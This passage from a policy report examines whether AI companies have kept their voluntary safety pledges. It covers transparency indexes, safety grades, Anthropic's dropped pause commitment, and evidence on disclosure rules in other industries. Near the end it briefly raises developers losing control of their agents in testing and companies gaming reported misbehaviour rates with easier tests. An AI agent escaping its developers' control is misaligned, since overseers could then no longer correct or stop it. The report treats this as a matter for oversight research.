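The EU then linked the code to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and allows fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Since July 2025 the audits have covered the commitments each platform has signed up to under the code, though platforms can still choose which commitments to sign.

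Many platforms signed up to fewer measures in early 2025 than in 2022. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, counted a 31% drop across the big platforms. The cuts were especially deep in support for fact-checkers. Google told the European Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

### Narrower promises or more reliable reports

These withdrawals are probably the best evidence that legal duties make companies promise less, because the platforms revised their commitments just before auditors would start to check them. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the platforms might have dropped these commitments anyway. Meta was ending its American fact-checking programme in the same months, for what seem to be mostly political reasons.

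SB 53 creates a similar incentive to promise less. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill requires companies to explain whether and how they manage risks but sets no standards for what they disclose. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, though it would have complied by promising five and running five. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep risk acceptably low regardless of what competitors did, although it blamed competition rather than the law.

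A shorter list of promises leaves the public better off when a company openly withdraws those it was never going to keep, much as firm B stops signing in the earlier example once detection becomes likely. The public loses when a company would have kept an ambitious promise most of the time but drops it for fear of being penalized for the exceptions.

The argument for penalties is that a company has little reason to admit anything embarrassing without them. But the American penalties may be too small to change this. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would gain $40 million by skipping a test it promised and releasing a model two weeks early. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the company would still gain $39 million even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of paying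 the maximum were above about 7%.

A company that is fined also gets bad publicity, and a prosecutor might find more than one violation. But a large fine does little if nobody finds the breach. Facebook could have faced enormous fines for violating the FTC's 2012 order, but its outside assessor gave it a good report while, according to the FTC, it was breaking that order. Illinois, which has small fines and a yearly audit, may well get more accurate reports than a state with large fines and no audit.

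Lawmakers can also write a minimum into law, which stops companies from narrowing their promises too far. Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023 but was still bound by the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million because its public archive of adverts was inadequate, it had obstructed researchers' access to data, and anyone could buy the blue tick that was supposed to show a verified account.

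## Have AI companies kept their pledges, and has public scoring changed what they do?

Researchers and campaigners have been grading AI companies on openness and safety since 2023, mostly by reading what the companies publish, so the grades mainly measure disclosure. A company's grade can rise because it began testing its models more carefully or because it began writing about tests it had always run, and readers can't tell which from the grade.

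### Scores for the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough assessment. They drew thirty yes-or-no questions from the wording of the 2023 White House pledge and answered each one for all sixteen signers, making 480 judgments. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so they didn't count leaks or press reports.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had five months to publish something, while the others had at least fifteen. The average was 53% in the results section of the published paper and 54% in its abstract, and other versions differ slightly.

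| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find flaws | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no images or audio got full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

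Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on model weights. The paper also gives the average score in this area as 23%. The two averages differ because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the zeros in their text but give it full marks in their detailed score table.

The scoring involved a good deal of judgment. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% before they discussed the rest with their co-authors. Vague promises caused much of the difficulty. Meta earned the point for a promise to protect children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers were stricter with Salesforce, which gave itself credit for a bug bounty. They withheld the point because the company didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

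The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were closer to what the pledge asked for, which seems likely because the White House had started with the best-known developers. The gap therefore doesn't show that signing early made companies behave better.

### What a zero means

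A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document, not that the company broke its promise. Seven of the eight promises did not require signers to publish such a document. A company may protect its model weights very well and prefer not to disclose how.

Later evidence suggests that some of the zeros were like this. In 2025, a Stanford-led team that shared two members with the earlier one asked companies about the same subject. It found that eight of the thirteen companies it scored disclosed how they protect their weights, some for the first time in response to its questions (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Some of these companies may have improved their security in the meantime, but others probably already had protections and had never written about them.

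Public reporting is the exception, because the companies did promise to publish. Scores ranged from 14% for Apple to 100% for Anthropic. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps promote them. According to the longer version of Wang and colleagues' study, only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A missing safety evaluation is fairly strong evidence of a broken promise, but not proof, because the researchers scored each company on its flagship model and the pledge covers only models above a certain level. The first seven signers promised reports on models more powerful than the industry's best, while the September group promised reports on models more powerful than their own company's best. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models might reasonably say it had nothing to report.

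The study also has no baseline from before the pledge, because nobody scored these companies in 2022. A company that was already doing everything in the pledge therefore gets the same 80% as one that changed its practices to comply.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it asked for a specific document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit of February 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signers had published one by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft, which it didn't replace with a finished version until August.

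The list had hardly changed by December 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the documents, still showed no framework from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not explained how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Of the four companies that joined the pledge later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, and 01.AI and Minimax had not.

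Six of the ten frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, came out in February 2025, the month of the deadline. It would be odd for so many companies to finish in the same month without a deadline. It almost certainly affected when they published, and for some it probably decided whether they published at all. This is about as clear an effect as any AI pledge has had, though it shows only a change in disclosure.

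Some published frameworks also left out things the companies had promised to include. The Midas Project (2025) checked the signers a week after the summit and found that most, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of the promise. The pledge asked companies to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. A company that sets a clear threshold may still not test its models against it.

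The elections accord of February 2024 left even less to check. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed it a year later, after the elections it was meant to protect. The review relied largely on the companies' own accounts of the steps they had taken. The accord required no regular reports or independent checks, so it was hard to establish how well the companies had kept their pledges. Even a full list of their steps wouldn't have shown how many deceptive videos they missed.

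### When researchers asked, companies answered

When company documents reveal little, researchers can ask the companies for more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to do this for AI. Its team scores developers of foundation models (large models that other products build on) out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much energy they used, and how they enforce their rules for users.

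The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators using only public information. The average score was 37. The second edition, in May 2024, used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. Fourteen companies submitted reports, and the average score rose to 58.

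Much of the rise came from this new information. On average, companies made new disclosures on 16.6 indicators, and these disclosures supplied about half of the total points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main model. Some also set up internal procedures for producing the reports. The indicators hadn't changed, so easier questions can't explain the improvement. Public scoring, together with a direct request, evidently gets companies to disclose more.

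A change in conduct is much harder to find here. A company can disclose how much electricity it uses without using any less. Some of the new points came from companies confirming that they didn't employ people to create training data, which is useful to know but was presumably also true the year before.

### Why the fall in 2025 is hard to read

In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score dropped to about 40. The team had changed the test, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less transparent.

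Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team reworked the rest, often to make them stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it had to list the abilities it had trained the model to have, so a company could lose the point by publishing the same description two years in a row.

The team also added four companies that scored low: xAI and Midjourney (14 each), Alibaba (26) and DeepSeek (32). Fewer companies cooperated. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of companies agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. The team left ten of the sixteen companies that didn't agree out of the index and compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources. This makes it harder for those six to earn points for anything they haven't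 already published.

A fairer comparison uses the six companies that the team has scored every time:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Their average fell by 11 points in 2025, compared with 17 or 18 for the whole index. For the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, a group that adds IBM, Writer and Mistral, the average fell only from 55 to 49. The stricter indicators could explain a drop of that size even if no company became more secretive.

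Some companies did become more secretive, though. Wan and colleagues found that some information had disappeared even on the few indicators that hadn't changed. OpenAI named the cloud provider it used for training in its 2024 disclosures but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had disclosed how many chips it trained on, but for its newer model it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. These are small omissions, but a tougher test can't explain them because the questions were the same in both years.

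Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, partly because the company became less open. Anyone could download the weights of the flagship model it submitted in 2024, but it did not release the weights of its 2025 flagship.

Companies mostly cite competition as their reason for not disclosing more. Google argued that rivals could combine computing figures with other details to work out its methods, and Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Some of it may be, but IBM still disclosed enough to score 95. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may ask harder questions because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model.

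The five largest American developers in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, public scoring can motivate a company to get out of last place but not to climb much higher. Even that may overstate its effect, since xAI and Midjourney tied for last and don't seem to have been concerned.

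A company's general openness is also a poor guide to whether it has kept a particular promise. IBM, which has the highest score in the index's history, had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, while xAI, which tied for last, had published its own.

The 2025 edition of the index seems to be the latest. The next one may well show companies disclosing more about their training data, because the EU can now enforce its rule that they publish a summary of that data. Any resulting rise in scores would be due to the law rather than the index.

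### Grades for safety as well as openness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, tries to grade safety as well as openness in its *AI Safety Index*. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the latest edition (July 2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

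The leading companies scored much higher on sharing information than on what the institute calls existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a B- and a D+, and Google DeepMind a B- and a D. In these reviewers' opinion, then, a company can tell the public a lot about its safety work without that work being good enough.

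Four companies had lower overall grades than in the previous winter, three had the same grades, and only Meta had improved. The industry doesn't seem to respond quickly to bad grades. But a company can get a lower grade without doing anything worse, because reviewers may expect more of it as its models become more powerful.

The grades rest mainly on public documents and press reports, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed, so the reviewers know little more about the companies' conduct than the public does. Several reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral complained that the approach penalises open models, whose safeguards are partly up to the customer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) itself cautioned that it was judging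 Chinese firms by norms of self-governance that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said that more than half of them now respond, though there was little interest at first. Tegmark is in a position to hear about such discussions, but he also has a motive to believe that his index works. Answering the survey changes what companies disclose, but he gave no example of a company that had tested a model differently because of its grade.

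Scores may work less directly, by giving campaigners information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index from Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded technology and telecom companies since 2015. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index had strengthened social movements by providing clear, newsworthy information. If AI scores work the same way, their effect would come later and be credited to someone else, for instance in the form of a new law.

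### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a safety framework, in which it promised to pause rather than build or release models it couldn't make acceptably safe. According to METR, the version in force at the end of 2025 still set conditions for halting both development and release. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the company's promise to meet that standard even if its competitors didn't.

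Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace, and would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument has some merit, because one company's pause would do little about other companies' models. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 the promise had probably become harder to keep, since the models were closer to the dangerous abilities in question and a pause would have meant giving up far more. A promise to stop is most valuable in this situation, and the public had some reason to think that Anthropic had already taken the competition into account.

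The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. OpenAI, for example, wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

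Anthropic dropped the promise, even though it should have been a favourable case for openness holding a company to its word. It has the best grade for sharing information in the institute's index, and METR's *Published company policies* lists every version since 2023, so anyone can compare the old and new wording. Five months after the change, Anthropic was still first in the index with the same C+, so dropping the promise doesn't seem to have hurt its standing there much.

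Anthropic disclosed its retreat openly, so the public knew at once and critics could dispute the company's own explanation. When OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power, the public learned of this about ten months later, through resignations and a leak.

In the same revision that weakened its commitments about its conduct, Anthropic promised to publish its regular Risk Reports. Someone who only counted published documents would have recorded an improvement.

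It is also unclear whether Anthropic's conduct has changed yet, or only its stated policy. No outsider has identified a model that the company would have stopped building under the old policy but continued building under the new one.

One retreat does not show that openness never prevents others. Some executives may have considered weakening a commitment, expected bad press and left it alone. The public record includes published retreats but not these cases, so it probably understates how well openness works. Public scrutiny may also have led Anthropic to keep its promise for longer than it would have in private.

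### How to find out whether scoring works

Whistleblowing policies show how hard it is to tell whether a public score changed what a company did. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, a few months after the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its policy in full. But by then AIWI had also run its campaign, California had passed SB 53, and the Stanford-led team had added whistleblower protection to its indicators. Any of these could have prompted Anthropic to publish the policy, or it might have done so anyway.

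Comparing companies that cooperate with those that don't is no better. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Part of the gap is real, because these companies disclosed things the researchers couldn't have found. But they were also more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes, they averaged 4.6 points, while the others averaged 3.5.

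The usual way to test whether publishing scores changes what companies do is to choose at random which scores to publish. Suppose researchers scored sixteen companies, published eight of the scores and kept the other eight secret. If the scores varied as much as those in the White House study, which had a standard deviation of about 20 points, publicity would have to raise scores by roughly 21 points before researchers could confidently distinguish its effect from chance with so few companies. Scoring every company before and after publication would help, because it would account for many of the lasting differences between companies, but researchers could still miss a modest effect.

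Choosing the questions at random would work better. For each company, the index team could draw fifty of the index's 100 indicators, ask only about those, and check all 100 six months later. With thirteen companies, that would give 650 items the team had asked about and 650 it hadn't. If companies had published clearly more on the first set, the requests must have caused the difference. The team could do this in its next edition with little extra work.

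That experiment would still measure only disclosure. To detect a change in conduct, researchers would need data that doesn't come from the company's own publications, such as how many planned tests staff completed or how often a bad result delayed a release. They would need this data from before the scoring began, and from similar companies that nobody scored. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could start collecting it, in confidence if necessary. Comparison companies would be harder to find among the largest developers, since nearly all have signed a pledge and every index includes them. Smaller developers would be a better place to start because the indexes mostly leave them out.

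The researchers should also measure some things that don't count towards the score, because a company under pressure to improve its grade may move people from unscored work to whatever earns points. If a safety team spent three months writing up old tests for an index and ran fewer new ones, the company's grade would rise while its models became less safe.

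## Did reporting change conduct in other industries?

In older industries, some companies changed their conduct, usually modestly, after they signed a pledge or had to publish a figure. Researchers could check this because they had better data than they have on AI companies. American factories have reported their pollution since the 1980s, government inspectors count safety violations in mines, and national surveys record what people earn. Most of the evidence on AI companies comes from what the companies publish, so it can't show whether reporting has changed how they behave.

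### From a published figure to a change in conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen rules that require organisations to publish facts about their products or practices. For such a rule to work, somebody has to read the information and act on it, perhaps by buying a different car. The company then has to notice and respond in the way lawmakers wanted.

This chain often breaks early. Since 1983 American employers have had to give workers data sheets on the hazardous chemicals they handle. Workers in one study understood only about 60% of the information, and a worker who understands all of it may still be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a safer chemical. The chain can also break at the end. Shoppers who read biscuit labels might switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not protect their hearts.

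One of the book's main success stories is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance since the late 1990s. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and they understand it because they know letter grades from school. Fung and colleagues reported that restaurants with a C lost revenue, kitchens became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

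The hospital result hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that California's largest salmonella outbreak on record had struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Hospital admissions then also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed how they graded restaurants. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but there is no longer good evidence that they kept people out of hospital. Before-and-after comparisons can easily go wrong like this, so the most useful studies also follow similar companies that didn't have to report.

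### Responsible Care: a pledge nobody checked

In 1980, 30% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry. By 1990, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, only 14% did. Polls also showed that the public mostly didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company's reputation suffered when others behaved badly. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt.

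Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say by how much. No outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described its approach as gentle and without enforcement, and it expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

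King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members of the programme had become cleaner. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. It then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type. About 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

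Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

The evidence that members did worse is fairly weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. But none of the tests showed that membership made companies cleaner.

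King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power, where a regulator backed the industry's own safety institute. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not explain the whole difference.

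#### Fewer accidents, and checks that changed little

Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected whether a company joined but shouldn't have affected accidents at a particular plant. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction.

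Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same in both calculations. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods indicate that an unchecked pledge improved safety. One likely reason is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. Members therefore had good reason to use what they learned from each other about preventing explosions, even with nobody checking.

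Responsible Care's later history suggests that outside checks may not be enough. From 2005 the programme required members to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. An unpublished 2013 draft of this research, which other researchers have cited, had reached the opposite conclusion. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

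The chemical industry's certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, so a company could pass without reducing its emissions. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors measured each plant's pollution for a regulator that could punish the plant. The White House accord's audits will probably be more like the chemical industry's certification, since they cover a company's internal controls.

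### The UN Global Compact: yearly reports without verification

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, is a pledge by companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It must report each year on what it has done, but the UN doesn't verify the reports. At first, the Compact removed companies only after four years without a report, and in 2009 it shortened the limit to two years.

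Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, said in 2010 that it deliberately made joining easy so that companies with serious problems could take part and learn from others. This is a reasonable hope, since strict conditions would keep out the companies with the most to improve.

*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) tested whether joining the UN Global Compact changed conduct at 2,950 large American companies between 2000 and 2010, of which 42 were members. It used analysts' ratings of each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Many strengths, such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, cost little to adopt. The concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour disputes in the supply chain, which cost much more to fix.

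Berliner and Prakash compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. On average, members gained about one more strength and half a concern more than non-members. They had adopted more good policies, as the Compact intended, but their serious problems had also grown. The pattern held when the researchers compared members only with companies of similar size, profits and industry.

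It is unclear why joining would make a company's problems worse. Some companies may have joined because they expected trouble, or may have drawn more attention from analysts after joining. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for both, and the result held, though the evidence on concerns became weaker. The sample included only 42 members, all listed in the United States, so the study is better evidence that the Compact failed to reduce serious problems than that it caused more of them.

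The yearly reports were little help in judging whether companies had changed their conduct. The Compact itself surveyed 40 large companies and found that their reports concentrated on commitments and management systems rather than performance. If the Compact had required each company to publish the same few figures every year, readers could have checked progress without relying on a ratings firm.

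### Toxic releases: figures without a comparison group

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a separate 1986 law made American factories report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Each plant must report a figure for each chemical, regardless of what its owner has promised.

Companies seem to have noticed when the US government first published Toxics Release Inventory data in 1989. James Hamilton found that listed companies named in that release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. King and Lenox reported that the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

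Nobody knows how much of this drop was due to the reporting. Every large factory in the covered industries had to report, so there was no comparable group of large factories that didn't. Congress also tightened its air pollution law in 1990, and some companies would have switched to cleaner equipment anyway.

Emissions may also have fallen less than the reports showed. Factories usually estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. According to the chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* in *Full Disclosure*, regulators collected the reports and added up the totals but had no strategy for ensuring the figures were accurate. In the early years, congressional investigators suggested that more than a third of the factories covered hadn't reported at all. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared reported emissions with readings from government air monitors, and found that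 the readings didn't always fall when factories reported large cuts.

A factory also drops out of the database when it uses less than a set amount of a chemical, commonly 10,000 pounds a year. A plant that reduces its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 therefore seems to have cut its emissions to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that such thresholds might account for up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts.

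The figures were also hard to use, because the government published how many pounds of each chemical were released but not how toxic it was. In 1998 the website Scorecard combined the releases with information on toxicity and exposure, ranked polluters, and let visitors search by postcode and email their representatives. Even then, a postcode search returned figures for the whole county. The law had not provided for a tool that residents could sensibly use, and it took twelve years and $1.5 million from a foundation to produce one.

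### Mine safety: old information in a new place

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about banks. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains that some sections also used financial filings to expose other practices, including unsafe working conditions. The act required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to include their safety records.

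The public could already find these records on a government website, so the rule changed where the information appeared and who was likely to read it. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule. Citations (violations government inspectors recorded) and injuries both fell by about 11% at the mines whose owners had to include the records in their SEC filings. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises a working version of the study, which covered 151 such owners and found a 13% fall in injuries.

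Investors paid attention to the filings. Government inspectors issue an imminent danger order when they find a hazard that could kill someone before the company can fix it, and the company must disclose the order within days. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the same research, found that such a disclosure reduced the company's value by an average of 0.39%, or nearly $4 million for a company worth $1 billion.

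The study is strong because inspectors, rather than the companies, count the citations. Its main weakness is that the new rule followed the Upper Big Branch explosion. That mine belonged to a listed company, and other listed companies may have tightened safety even without the rule because they feared lawsuits or angry shareholders. The researchers also found some evidence that the mines became less productive, possibly because of the safety improvements.

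### Carbon and pay in Britain

Since 2013 Britain has required companies listed on major stock exchanges to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in gross profit margins. The study used emissions data that companies had to have independently verified for the EU's carbon market, rather than figures from their annual reports.

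As with the mines, much of the information was already public for individual plants. The new rule put each company's total emissions in a document that its directors had to approve. But Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, and comparisons with other countries may not fully separate the effects of the two policies. The carbon market's data also omit plants outside Europe, so the study can't show whether companies moved some of their emissions there.

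Since 2018, Britain has required employers with at least 250 staff to report the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay every year. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2025) used pay data from a national survey to compare employers just above this size with those just below it. The rule narrowed the pay gap at the larger employers by about a fifth.

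The companies narrowed the gender pay gap by giving men smaller raises, not by paying women more. Whether the rule succeeded depends on whether it was meant to make pay more equal or to raise women's pay. Researchers found that an earlier reporting rule in Denmark also narrowed the gap by slowing the growth of men's pay.

The British study's design is good because an employer with 260 staff should be much like one with 240. But it can't show how the large employers that newspapers write about responded, such as a bank with 50,000 staff. Employers calculate the figures they report, and the Financial Times found in 2017 that about one in twenty early filings contained statistically improbable numbers. The researchers avoided this problem by using the survey instead.

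### When did conduct change?

| | Who produces the figure | Compared with | What changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No common figure; members assess themselves | Other chemical companies | Pollution fell no faster; accidents fell | Companies chose to join |
| UN Global Compact | No common figure; members write their own reports | Other large American companies | More good policies, no fewer serious problems | Only 42 members |
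| Toxics Release Inventory | The factory, often by estimate | No group outside the rule | Reported emissions fell sharply | Unclear cause and doubtful data |
| Mine-safety filings | Government inspectors, for citations | Mines whose owners don't file with the SEC | About 11% fewer citations and injuries | A disaster months earlier |
| UK carbon reporting | The company | Other European companies | About 8% lower emissions | Other British climate policy |
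| UK pay gap reporting | The employer | Slightly smaller employers | Gap closed by about a fifth | Says little about the largest employers |

The three rules that require a specific figure and have a comparison group had the clearest effects. The two pledges let companies choose what to report, and neither reduced the costly harm it most obviously targeted. This fits the idea that figures must be comparable in order to change conduct. But the three rules were also laws, and companies might take a figure more seriously because the law requires them to publish it.

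Outside measurement seems to matter less than one might expect. Inspectors issued the mine citations, but British employers calculate their own pay gaps and still changed what they paid. A pay gap is easy to calculate from payroll records, and thousands of employees know roughly what they earn, so an employer that invented its figure would run some risk of being caught. Outside measurement is probably more important for pollution, which people usually can't see.

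The evidence on whether reporting changes conduct only if someone can act on the information is also less clear than *Full Disclosure* suggests. Investors could sell a mining company's shares, and some apparently did. Nobody has to buy less from an employer with a large pay gap, but Blundell, Duchini and colleagues found signs that the employers most exposed to public scrutiny narrowed their gaps the most, so embarrassment may have been enough.

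Cost explains more of the differences. Slowing men's raises saves an employer money, and British companies cut carbon without a clear loss of profit. Members of the Global Compact adopted cheap policies but didn't fix expensive problems. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents because accidents hurt its members. Reporting seems to work best when the change costs companies little, and none of these studies found that it led a company to give up a large part of its profits. That is discouraging for promises to delay or cancel an AI model, which could cost a developer far more than a cheap policy such as a recycling programme.

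### Improving the figure instead of the conduct

A company under pressure to improve a reported figure may find an easier way to do it than improving its conduct. Suppose an employer has 100 men who earn an average of £25 an hour and 100 women, of whom 60 earn £25 and 40 work as cleaners for £12.50. The women's average is £20, so the gender pay gap is 20%. If the employer transfers the cleaners to a contractor, the gap falls to zero, even though nobody's pay has changed.

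American power plants above a certain size have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions since 2010. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that these plants became cleaner. But companies that also owned plants the rule didn't cover shifted some emissions to those plants.

Gaming can also hurt people directly. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that surgeons responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker heart patients then had worse outcomes. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed.

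An AI developer that had to publish how often its models misbehaved during testing could similarly improve its percentage by running more easy tests and fewer hard ones. It might also stop looking for new kinds of misbehaviour, and reporting would then leave the public less safe than before. A rule that let an outsider choose a sample of the tests could reduce this risk, though the developer would still know far more about its model's weaknesses.

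### How AI reports compare

The last chapter of *Full Disclosure* lists six conditions under which publishing information is likely to work. The first is that the public lacks information that a report could provide. AI reports easily meet this condition because they could tell the public, for example, how often a developer loses control of its agents in testing. They meet the other five only in part or not at all.

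#### Agreed measures

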